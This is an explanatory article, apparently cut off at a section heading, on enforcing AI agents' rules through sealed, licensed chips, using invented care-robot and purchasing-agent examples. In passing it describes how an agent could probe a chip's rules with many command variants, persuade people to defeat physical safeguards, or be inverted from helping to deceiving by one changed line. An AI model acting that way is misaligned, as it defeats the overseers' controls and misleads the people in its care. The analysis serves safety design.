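# Hardware-enforced value constraints for AI: sealed chips and their licensing by an independent body

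## What is proposed, and what a reader needs to know to judge it

A hardware-enforced value constraint is a rule about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, set by someone other than the system's user and enforced by a chip instead of the system's own software. The idea concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions, in software or through a machine, with little step-by-step direction. Several researchers have proposed parts of a scheme in which such agents run only on sealed chips, or act only through them. A sealed chip, which includes its enclosure, is meant to prevent anyone from reading or changing its rules and keys without authorization. An independent body would examine and license each chip design before agents built on it reach the public. An early fictional version of the idea appears in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which every robot leaves the factory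 with three laws built into its brain.

An AI agent is useful only when it has broad access to the computer it works on. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) points out that the same access may let the agent reach the settings and permissions that are supposed to restrain it. The case for hardware starts from this weakness in software controls, since the agent could not rewrite a control inside the chip.

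The proposal claims that people can write values as rules exact enough for a machine to test, that hardware can hold an agent to those rules even against the chip owner's wishes, and that an independent body can tell which chip designs do this and license those. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. If a rule is badly written, a perfectly sealed chip will still enforce it, and the seal will make the mistake harder to correct. A good rule does little good if a hobbyist can open the chip at home. And if the examiners cannot tell a sound design from a poor one, the buyer learns nothing from their license.

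### A care robot and a purchasing agent

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company sells a household care robot that helps a frail man out of bed, brings him his medicine and clears the floor. Planning software built on a large AI model decides what the robot does next and sends commands to its motors. Every command has to pass through a sealed chip, which has the only wires to the motors. The chip stores a few rules and blocks any command that breaks one. Under these rules, the gripper may not squeeze a person with more than a set force, the arm must slow down when someone is within reach, and the robot may not block a door to keep the man in his room.

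The force limit is easy, since it needs a number and a sensor. The rule about the door is much harder, because the chip would have to detect where the man is and whether he is trying to leave. Even stopping is not always safe, because a robot that freezes halfway through a lift leaves the man hanging in the air.

A second invented example is a software agent that runs in a data center and does a company's purchasing. Its model runs on accelerators, chips such as data-center GPUs that are made for the arithmetic AI models need. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The agent has no motors and acts by sending messages such as orders, emails and payments. The accelerator does long runs of multiplication whether a payment is fraudulent or honest, and there is no single wire on which to put a gate. Anyone who copies the weights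 can also run the same agent on other chips, whereas someone who copies the robot's planner still needs a robot.

The data center's one big advantage is that it has guards, logs and an address inspectors can visit. The robot spends years in a private house, where its owner could try to open it with ordinary tools. So the robot's seal looks harder to keep intact, even though its rules look easier to enforce at the moment of action.

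### Who has proposed which part

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for hardware enforcement in a few closing paragraphs of *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Some people will deploy unsafe AI on purpose, and Russell thinks policing the spread of software is essentially impossible. High-end chips are easier to control because only a few producers make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell therefore suggests requiring computers to check each piece of software for safety properties before running it, and to reject any that lacks them. This would replace type-A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, with type-B machines, which "run nothing unless it's known to be safe".

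At first the check could be as simple as looking for the signature of an authorized software producer. Later, each program would carry its own proof of safety, which Russell prefers partly because it would avoid the need for restrictive licensing authorities. So Russell supports the hardware claim, but supports the licensing claim only reluctantly.

In the same testimony, Russell says that nobody yet knows how to write a useful safety criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human existence, which is a problem for anyone who wants type-B machines soon. For now, Russell offers minimum requirements, such as no self-replication and no breaking into other computers, and calls them necessary but not sufficient for safety. A type-B machine with only those rules would still run plenty of dangerous software. Type-B machines also check a program only once, before it starts, while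 the chip in the care robot checks every command.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose both kinds of check as part of a larger program. The program centers on "provable contracts", secure hardware that tests whether an action complies with a formal specification before a device carries it out. The device might be a drone, a GPU, a robot or a factory. A formal specification states a rule exactly enough for a machine to test an action or a program against it. Higher-level "meta-contracts" limit how anyone may create or change these contracts. One meta-contract might fix a voting procedure for amendments, and another might require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level, they write, a meta-contract might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

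The proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The attack would meet a barrier at each stage: the design software would not output a harmful molecule, the GPUs would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesizer would not start, and the drones would not take off. Building such a system would take three steps: use AI to discover useful algorithms, use AI to rewrite them as code that carries a mathematical proof of its compliance, and set a worldwide standard for hardware that runs only such code. The proposal compares the result to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

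The proposal's strong point is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Its proponents cite a proof checker of about 300 lines of code, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. The part of the chip that everyone has to trust could therefore stay small. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and the passage on human values gives no example of a value in formal notation. The worked examples are narrower, such as a guarantee that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. The proponents also expect that the programs that finally run on such hardware will generally not be neural networks, whose insides are too messy to verify. Today's leading agents are neural networks, so having to replace them is one of the proposal's drawbacks.

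Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, comes at the problem from decision analysis and proposes six mandates for legislators. Developers would build the first three into the AI system:

1. Its actions must stay within existing ethics, laws and regulations.
2. People must be able to intervene and override it, where it could cause death or serious damage.
3. It may spend a user's resources only with that user's authorization.

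Society would impose the other three from outside:

4. AI gets a class of identity distinct from that of humans.
5. AI may not own resources.
6. AI may not vote or hold office.

Tao's view of values is more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's. Tao considers it nearly impossible to merge the values of eight billion people into one formula, and proposes that the user's wishes supply the goal while existing law limits how the agent pursues it. This makes the rule-writing claim easier to defend, though Tao admits that laws conflict with one another and that ethical norms are ambiguous. Developers or outside testers would show compliance by running the system through many scenarios, and the law might also require independent certification. After a violation that was not the user's fault, the developer would have to modify, retrain, test and recertify every copy.

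The physical part of Tao's proposal uses analog safeguards rather than a sealed chip. Tao reasons that software can move only what people have put under digital control, so critical switches that stay analog have to be changed by hand. Tao also proposes separate power switches for the motors and the AI's chips. On the care robot, the motor switch would stop the arm but leave the planner able to call a nurse, while the chip switch would shut down the planner as well. Tao concedes that an AI might get around these safeguards by persuading a person to do the physical work or by directing other robots to do it.

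Most of the detailed engineering comes from people with a purpose other than enforcing values. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mainly concerns export controls and the oversight of large training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a guarantee processor, which is sealed in with an accelerator and checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules. The rules in this literature mostly concern who has a chip, where it is and how much computing it does, all of which a chip can measure or prove fairly directly. It can't do the same for kindness, consent or honesty, so enforcing values would mean using hardware designed for easier rules.

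### Signatures, the root of trust and one start-up check

All of these schemes rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signer first reduces the message to a short fingerprint called a hash, which changes if even one character of the message changes. The signer then computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where *sk* is the secret key and H(*m*) is the hash of the message *m*. The checker runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), where *pk* is the public key, and gets a yes or no. A yes means that the holder of *sk* signed exactly this message. If the message is a program, a yes shows who vouched for it but not whether it is safe.

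Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The root of trust is the small part of a chip, including its built-in key, that every other check depends on. An attestation is a signed statement, produced by a chip, that identifies the chip and the software it is running.

Here is how a signed start-up check might work in the care robot. The attestation steps follow Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which is about chips for cloud computing.

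1. At the factory, the maker writes the licensing body's public key into memory that nothing can later overwrite. The maker also gives the chip a secret key of its own and enters the matching public key in a registry.
2. Someone switches the robot on. The root of trust runs before any other software.
3. It reads the firmware from storage, computes the hash and checks the firmware's signature against the built-in public key.
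4. If the signature is wrong, the chip halts and the motors stay dead. If it is right, the firmware starts, and checks the file of rules in the same way.
5. The chip writes a report of the hashes it has computed and signs the report with its own secret key.
6. An attestation service finds the chip's public key in the registry, checks the signature, compares the hashes with an approved list and returns a certificate.
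7. Anyone who has to rely on the robot, such as a pharmacy about to release medicine to it, can ask for the certificate first.

The scheme depends on two secret keys. Someone who extracts a chip's own key can impersonate one robot, while someone who steals the licensing body's key can sign new firmware for every robot that accepts its signature. The check shows only that the approved firmware started. It doesn't detect flaws in that firmware, and the certificate looks the same if an attacker later exploits one.

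### What exists in late 2026

No chip in service in early December 2026 appears to hold an agent to value rules under a license from an outside body, but the component technologies are common. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized apps, Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100 AI accelerator, which has keys fused in at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature at start-up and can produce attestation reports. All of these mechanisms establish what code a chip is running, but they don't evaluate what an agent does with it.

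Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Export controls and physical inspection are deployable now. On-chip counters that measure computing and embedded switches that turn the chip off still need research and development, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. A lock that several governments must open together is speculative. None of the 20 mechanisms tests an agent's individual actions against a rule, as the care robot's chip would. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a fairly detailed but unbuilt design for the off-switch, in which thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip each check for a current authorization.

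Ma and Forzani came closer to a test by simulating an Nvidia A100 accelerator running typical AI workloads and restricting parts of its memory system. Cutting one resource to an eighth slowed the work by up to 80 percent, and the restriction needed very little added circuitry. As a value constraint, this throttle is crude because it slows the agent down whatever the agent is doing, so some other mechanism has to decide when to apply it. In their comparison of existing safeguards, training and filtering work on the meaning of what a model does, but in software that a capable model may get around. The hardware controls they list are harder to get around, but work on quantities such as speed or total computing power. A value constraint in hardware would have to work on meaning and be equally hard to get around, and their comparison includes no safeguard that does both.

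The announced product closest to this proposal is Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform of September 28, 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026) describes it as open-source software plus a reference system design that keeps agents within set boundaries. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* that it can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. The platform is a real step toward hardware that restrains agents, but a reference design is a plan for other firms to build from, and a vendor's platform does not provide licensing by an independent body. On a smaller scale, the company OPAQUE has a standard that locks a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence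 and no real chips.

Two US bills propose simpler controls, and neither sets rules for an AI agent's individual actions. The Chip Security Act, which was still under negotiation in November, would require ways to verify where exported AI chips are. The chip industry's association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The committee text of March 2026 would not require a change to the chip itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic on-site audits would count as a "chip security mechanism". The other bill would require shutdown switches for models that cost $100 million or more to train, and would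 let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a full stop (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026).

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure chips well enough for its own, simpler purposes. Ansari adds about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### Who might want to defeat the chip

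Whether a seal is good enough depends on who wants to break it. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that here the attackers may be the users, who have physical access to the chip. The owner of the care robot may have innocent reasons for breaking the seal, such as that the robot is too slow or will not hand over a second painkiller.

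The maker knows the design better than any examiner, and loses sales if the rules make the robot clumsy. It could leave a hidden way around the rules, and O'Gara and colleagues note that growing complexity makes secret circuits harder to find. Insiders are a separate worry. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties with access to a chip before anyone uses it. A state can outspend all these attackers, and can also order a maker or a licensing body on its own territory to cooperate.

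The remaining adversary is the agent. Ma and Forzani treat an AI model as an insider threat that may run code on the host computer, interact with the operating system and modify the low-level programs it runs on the accelerator. They assume that it cannot alter the chip's circuits and that the throttle has no interface visible to software. They observe that most earlier hardware proposals assume human attackers. The care robot's chip cannot be isolated from software as completely as the throttle, because it has to accept commands from the software it restricts, and that software could use each command to probe for a mistake in the rules.

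CNAS distinguishes three settings in which a chip must resist attack, based on how much attackers will spend and how much they mind getting caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, they will spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care who finds out. A family that downloads a tool to speed up its robot belongs in the minimal setting, a care-home chain that quietly pays an engineer to alter 500 robots belongs in the covert one, and a hostile army that has captured a truckload of robots belongs in the open one.

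The requirements for the seal depend on where the chip is used. CNAS thinks it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent traces where inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari argues for that standard even in international agreements. The standard suits data centers but works badly for care robots, which would be in too many homes to inspect, so the traces would go unseen and wouldn't deter tampering.

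The agent fits none of the three settings well, because they rank attackers by budget and by fear of discovery. Thousands of copies of the same planner can each try a slightly different command at almost no cost, and designers cannot count on an agent to fear discovery as a company would. The agent cannot physically tamper with the chip, however, unless it can get a person to help. For the care robot, the cautious choice is to build the channel between planner and chip to withstand an openly adversarial attacker, even in a house where nobody would tamper with the hardware.

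## Writing values as rules that a chip can check

Before a chip can enforce a value, someone has to write the value as a yes-or-no test. How hard that is depends mostly on what information the test needs. Physical limits, such as a maximum force or speed, need a sensor reading and a number to compare it with. Signed facts, such as that a certain model passed a certain test, need a digital signature from someone who has already checked them. Classifier judgments need a model trained on labeled examples to sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. Open-ended values, such as "do no harm", need a forecast of what an action will lead to and some way to rank the results.

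### The care robot's rules, written out

A physical limit for the care robot might be "Cut power to the gripper when its force sensor reads more than 40 newtons." (The numbers in these rules are made up.) A chip can test that exactly. But the rule is meant to protect people, and it also applies when the robot grips a jam jar, so the robot may be unable to open it. The company could add "when the gripper is holding a person", but then the chip would have to recognize things like an arm under a blanket, which it can't do exactly.

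A rule that relies on a signed fact might read: "Start the planner only if its hash carries an unexpired signature from the testing laboratory." The chip can check the signature by arithmetic, but the laboratory had to use judgment in choosing which situations to test. The signature is equally valid if nobody tested the planner with a man whose hands shake. Similarly, a pharmacy can sign the drug, the dose and the hour, and the chip can check all three, but the signature doesn't show that the right pill is in the gripper.

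For the door, a classifier judgment might read: "Do not close a door when the classifier puts the chance that the man wants to go through it above 20 percent." Nobody has a definition of "wants to go through it" to check the score against, so the rule is less exact than its threshold suggests. In practice, the definition is whatever function the classifier learned in training, including its mistakes. For example, if a man likes to stand in the doorway and chat, the classifier may keep scoring him above 20 percent, and the door would stay open.

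"Do not harm the man" is the hardest value to write as a rule. Suppose he refuses his heart medicine. The robot overrides him if it insists, but he may fall ill if it gives up. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) discusses a rule for this case from earlier work by Anderson and Anderson. The robot accepts the refusal if the benefit of taking the medicine and the harm of skipping it are both below a set threshold. A chip could check this once it had the two figures, which the paper suggests getting from a health worker or a database. The open-ended value then becomes a signed fact, and whoever enters the figures makes the moral judgment. Most open-ended values that end up on a chip will probably get there this way.

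### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put a value check between a robot's planner and its actuators came from military research. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a project on lethal autonomous robots to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. The project aimed to hold such robots to the same laws of war and rules of engagement as human soldiers. The first year was spent surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second on design, and the third on building and testing a prototype.

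The prototype's central part is the ethical governor, whose name comes from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It stores each constraint as a small record. The record gives a type (forbidding or obligating), an origin such as the laws of war, a switch that makes the constraint active or inactive, a description for the human operator, and a logical form for the machine. The ban on attacking cultural property has this logical form:

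TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The first term means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The design keeps constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for one mission go into short-term memory.

When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

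1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If any of them comes out true, it suppresses the shot and reports which one.
3. It evaluates the active obligations. If none of them comes out true, it suppresses the shot as well.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least collateral damage and still destroys the target. If even the best one does more damage than the target's importance allows, it suppresses the shot.

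With prohibitions *f*₁ to *f*ₘ and obligations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula:

permit only if (not *f*₁ and … and not *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or … or *o*ₙ)

So the absence of a prohibition is not enough. The robot also needs a positive reason to fire, and otherwise it holds its fire.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the enemy soldiers were at a funeral in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings. The people in the taxi might still die, but that was within the limits in the table of acceptable damage. The weapon statistics and the table were hypothetical.

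The formula would fit on a very small chip, which would make it easier to seal. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. Arkin's group assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle, and gave the governor a certainty threshold to apply. "TargetDiscriminated" is therefore a classifier's judgment, and the formula is only as reliable as the classifier. *How to make ethical robots* (Zyga, 2012) quotes Arkin as saying that telling combatants from noncombatants is a hard perception problem, and that in many domains it is hard even to define ethical behavior.

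Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the same framework should work for service robots, and that the group had developed a version for health care. The governor, however, relies on a harmless default, since a drone that holds its fire can usually try again later. The care robot has no such default in the middle of a lift, so its maker would have to write one for each stage, such as lowering the man back onto the bed.

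The design also lets an operator override the governor by forbidding any shot. To permit a shot that the governor has refused, two people must sign off, and a message goes to military lawyers for review. A sealed chip could similarly require two signatures and log the override. Even Arkin was unsure whether the US military planned to use any of this. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

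### The ethical layer, and how one line inverts it

Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer evaluates an action by its predicted results, whereas the governor relies mostly on the facts at the moment of firing. Predicting results is closer to what "do no harm" requires. About once a second, the layer generates a handful of alternative actions, simulates where each would leave the robot and the person, and scores each outcome. If the best score beats the worst by more than 0.2, the layer overrides the robot's controller and makes the robot carry out the best action, so it can compel an action as well as block one.

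Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested what happens when someone tampers with the score. They put two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimeters tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 meters. One robot stood in for a human, and the other was its helper. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. The experimenters told only the helper which was right, and the "human" set off toward one of them. The helper could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. Its prediction module assumed that the "human" would go wherever the helper pointed.

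The score for each robot depends on *d*, its final distance in meters from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a meter away scores almost 1. The "human's" score is *q*ₕ and the helper's own is *q*ₑ. The three experiments used the same code except for the one line that sets which score to maximize.

| Version | Score it maximizes | "Human" heads for the right button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
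|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Helper does nothing | Helper points to the right button, and the "human" switches |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Helper walks to the right button and blocks the "human" | Helper walks to the right button, and the "human" loses |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Helper points to the wrong button, and the "human" switches | Helper does nothing |

The published traces show three runs of each situation. A robot that followed the helper's pointing played the human, so the experiments provide little evidence about how easily a real person would be fooled. They do show that switching a robot from helping to harming takes only a small change in the code, because both need the same predictions about the other party and differ by a minus sign in how the robot uses them.

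The 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* recommended ethical robots, provided that legislation backed them up. The 2018 conference version was more pessimistic. It concluded that the risk of someone corrupting the rules raises "serious doubts over the wisdom" of ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that the benefits had seemed to outweigh the risks two years earlier.

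Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, about settings that a user or technician can change, and most of all about hackers who gain access to the rules of a whole fleet. They consider several defenses, including hard-coded rules, encryption, and a robot that authenticates its rules with a secure server, but expect determined hackers to get past them, if necessary by stealing the keys. A sealed chip is a stronger version of these defenses, so it partly answers the worries about settings and hackers, but it does not protect against a manufacturer who puts in the minus sign before sealing the chip.

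The two versions of the paper also differ on what should happen when authentication fails. In the 2016 version the failure disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps operating without them. Either could be the wrong choice when a man is halfway out of bed.

Inversion matters much less for physical limits. If someone reverses the care robot's force rule, the gripper drops whatever it holds gently and crushes the rest, and the family will notice on the first day. An inverted ethical layer is harder to spot. For example, when the "human" was already making a mistake, the aggressive robot stood still, as a helpful robot does when a person needs no help. This is a good reason to limit a chip's rules to plain vetoes where possible, and to leave out any model of what the person wants.

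### Whether a proof about a rule says anything about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro developed their idea of provable compliance further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper written with Russell and others. Its framework has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the model.

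Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs apply only to a model of the world, not to the world itself. A proof is a deduction about symbols, so it applies to a real drone or virus only if it rests on a correct model of the relevant physics or biology and accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but no proof covered the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA synthesizer makes nothing harmful would require simulating a virus in a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation from 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

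Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the framework shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time directly working out what could go wrong.

Omohundro answers that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. The AI itself can stay unverified if a gatekeeper checks a proof before each output takes effect. Proof-carrying code, covered in the next section, works on the same principle. Omohundro says the DNA proposal never required a simulated body. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no other sequences. This again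 replaces an open-ended value, "make nothing harmful", with a signed fact.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, gives the most detailed defense in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be sound without being exact, because soundness only requires every statement in it to be true, however vague. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. An engineer can therefore prove useful things from a rough model by erring on the safe side. If sensor readings later contradict the model, a monitor hands control to a simpler backup system. Sometimes it is enough to prove that the backup could still recover if it took over a moment from now, which is much easier than proving that the main system will always be safe.

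Suppose the care robot's arm moves at 0.5 meters per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. It then needs 0.35 seconds to stop and travels 0.1125 meters in that time. Assume that the man never moves faster than 1.6 meters per second, so he covers at most 0.56 meters while the arm stops, and that the distance sensor is never off by more than 0.05 meters. If the arm starts braking whenever the sensor reads 0.7225 meters or less, the sum of these three distances, it will have stopped by the time the two can touch.

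That proof holds only while the brakes, the sensor and the man stay within the assumed bounds, but it doesn't require explaining why the man moves. If he trips and falls toward the arm at 3 meters per second, the proof no longer holds. The arm will also stop many times when there is no danger, and the rule has to be off during a lift because the arm has to touch him.

Some of the disagreement is about what the defenders promise. Dickson thinks they claim failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so one might prove that the chance of a certain harm stays below a stated bound. Ammann agrees, and adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, but that in this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them.

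The defenders have the stronger argument on physical limits. Dickson is right that the proof depends on its assumptions, but engineers can measure braking distances and sensor errors and leave a margin. For signed facts, the proof fully covers the signature check, and the remaining dispute is whether the machine matches its paperwork. Ammann proposes authenticating the machine cryptographically, using tamper-resistant hardware of the kind that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes. The proof then depends on the seal, so it can't also be evidence that the seal is good.

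Dickson's objection is much stronger against classifier judgments. One can prove that the motor stops whenever the classifier outputs "danger", but nobody can prove that the classifier is right without a formal definition of danger. The two sides disagree less about open-ended values than they seem to. Ammann says the approach fits fields with solid science, such as running an electrical grid, but suits poorly any problem that depends on what individual people will do. Formally specifying safety for a chatbot also seems intractable to Ammann, because natural language is so open-ended. Both difficulties apply to the examples here, since the care robot's door rule depends on what one man will do and the purchasing agent works largely through emails.

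Both sides expected AI to get better at proving theorems, and it has. The remaining work is writing the specification and the model, and Dickson saw much less evidence that AI would help with that.

### What a wrong block costs

A checker can miss violations or block legitimate actions, and rule-writers tend to think mostly about the missed violations. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 10,000 legitimate actions a day and the checker, applying one rule, wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of them, or 10 a day. If a large order takes 200 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the checker wrongly blocks at least one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If there were twenty rules, each with its own 0.1 percent error rate, the checker would stop the agent nearly 200 times a day.

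This problem is worse because real violations are rare. If one action in 100,000 breaks a rule and the checker catches 95 percent of these violations, it will make one correct catch about every ten and a half days and produce about 105 false alarms in the same period. A clerk who has to review every block will soon approve them all without reading them, including the real violations.

Real classifiers have error rates in this range. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a set of classifiers trained to stop its chatbot from helping with dangerous weapons raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the purchasing agent would lose 38 actions a day. The same classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Even at the lower rate, an agent that could try 16 variants of a forbidden action would have about an even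 chance of getting one through, if the attempts were independent. These figures come from conversations, so they are only a rough guide to how a classifier would do on payments or motor commands.

Wrong blocks are an even bigger problem on the robot, because it acts so often. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a planner that sends 50 motor commands a second would have one wrongly blocked every 20 seconds on average. In practice the errors would come in bursts, when the light is bad or the man is under a blanket. It therefore makes more sense to check a rule that relies on a classifier once per task, such as closing a door, than once per command. The chip can check simple physical limits on every command, as long as the threshold is far enough above the sensor's noise.

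Makers can loosen the threshold so that the chip wrongly blocks fewer actions, but it will then miss more violations. In ordinary software, they can adjust the threshold after a week of complaints. On a sealed chip, each adjustment needs an authorized update, so a bad threshold will annoy people for longer, and some owners will look for a way around the chip.

### When rules conflict

A list of only prohibitions can't contradict itself as long as doing nothing is always allowed. Problems arise when the list also includes duties to act, or when doing nothing can itself cause harm.

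The usual remedy is to rank the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield did this with Asimov's three laws, using the same NAO robots. The robot was to protect humans first, then obey orders, then protect itself. The score took the robot's own safety into account only when the "human" was safe and had given no order. The ranking worked as intended in all four experiments. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, walked there when ordered to, and stepped in to stop the "human" from reaching danger. In the last experiment, it put off an order to stop the "human" first, then carried the order out.

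A fixed ranking can still give bad answers outside the laboratory. If preventing harm always comes before obedience, the care robot will carry the man in from the garden every time the evening turns cold, whatever he says. It will soon keep him in his room, which the door rule was meant to prevent. Anderson and Anderson, whose medicine rule appeared above, rank four duties for medical robots: respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources fairly. They let the order change from case to case. That suits medicine better, but it requires a classifier or a person to recognize which case the system is in.

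Honesty causes a similar problem. In the work that Zyga describes, Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot caring for people with Alzheimer's disease may sometimes need to deceive them to give treatment. They also want robots to respect the dignity and autonomy of the people in their care. Some families would accept the lie and others would be appalled, so a chip would impose a value that some families reject whether it forbade all deception or allowed it.

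### Existing law as the rule set

Tao's proposal avoids some of these choices by letting existing law limit what an agent may do for its user. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop that idea in much more detail in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents to be loyal to the people they serve but to refuse illegal orders. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. They worry most about henchmen in government, where human officials can refuse an unlawful order and where legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent.

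Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, and doubted that code could capture open-ended terms such as "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that translation unnecessary. The models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so developers could train an agent to follow the law in general, and the agent could look up the relevant rules and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) most important, and are open to letting an agent take some legal risk rather than requiring it to obey every law perfectly.

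They prefer law to values for practical reasons as well as democratic ones. They argue that law has more legitimacy in a republic than the values of a few AI developers. People largely agree on where to find the law, it tends to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts settle disputes about what it means, while ethics has no court. This is a strong argument for law as a source of rules, but it doesn't settle who decides which laws go on a chip. The later section on the licensing body covers that question.

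The proposal relies on the model itself to follow the law, and a chip can't directly check whether a model respects the law. The chip could run a second model to judge whether each proposed action is legal, but that model would be a classifier, with all the errors just described. Or the chip could check for a signature showing that the agent passed an evaluation of law-following before deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend such an evaluation, with a minimum score, for high-stakes uses such as government work. They also mention technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure, and a chip that requires the signature would be one such measure. The chip can verify the signature exactly, but the signature only shows that the agent behaved well in a test, and the agent may behave differently on the job.

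Laws also differ between countries. This is manageable for the care robot, because it is in one place at a time. Following Arkin's split memory, the chip could keep a few rules that hold everywhere in long-term memory and load a signed file of rules for the country it is in. It would then need a trustworthy way to find its location, because otherwise the owner could make it load the file for the most permissive country.

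The purchasing agent is harder to write rules for because its user may be in one country, the supplier in another and the data center in a third. Applying the strictest rule on each point works until one country requires the agent to keep a record that another requires it to delete. Companies handle such conflicts by asking a lawyer and accepting some risk. A chip that blocks both keeping and deleting the record would still leave the agent breaking one of the two laws.

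The legitimacy argument is also weaker abroad, because it depends on elected legislatures passing the laws and independent courts reviewing them. In a country with neither, a law-following chip would enforce a censorship statute as firmly as a ban on fraud.

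## Where in the hardware the check can sit

A chip can check a rule only if it receives the facts the rule depends on. Engineers could put the check between the agent and the outside world, at the point where a program loads, beside the accelerator, in the encryption around the model's weights, or in the accelerator's wiring. These placements differ in what information the check receives, what it can stop, how much it slows the agent, and how people can change the rules later.

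### A gate on actions

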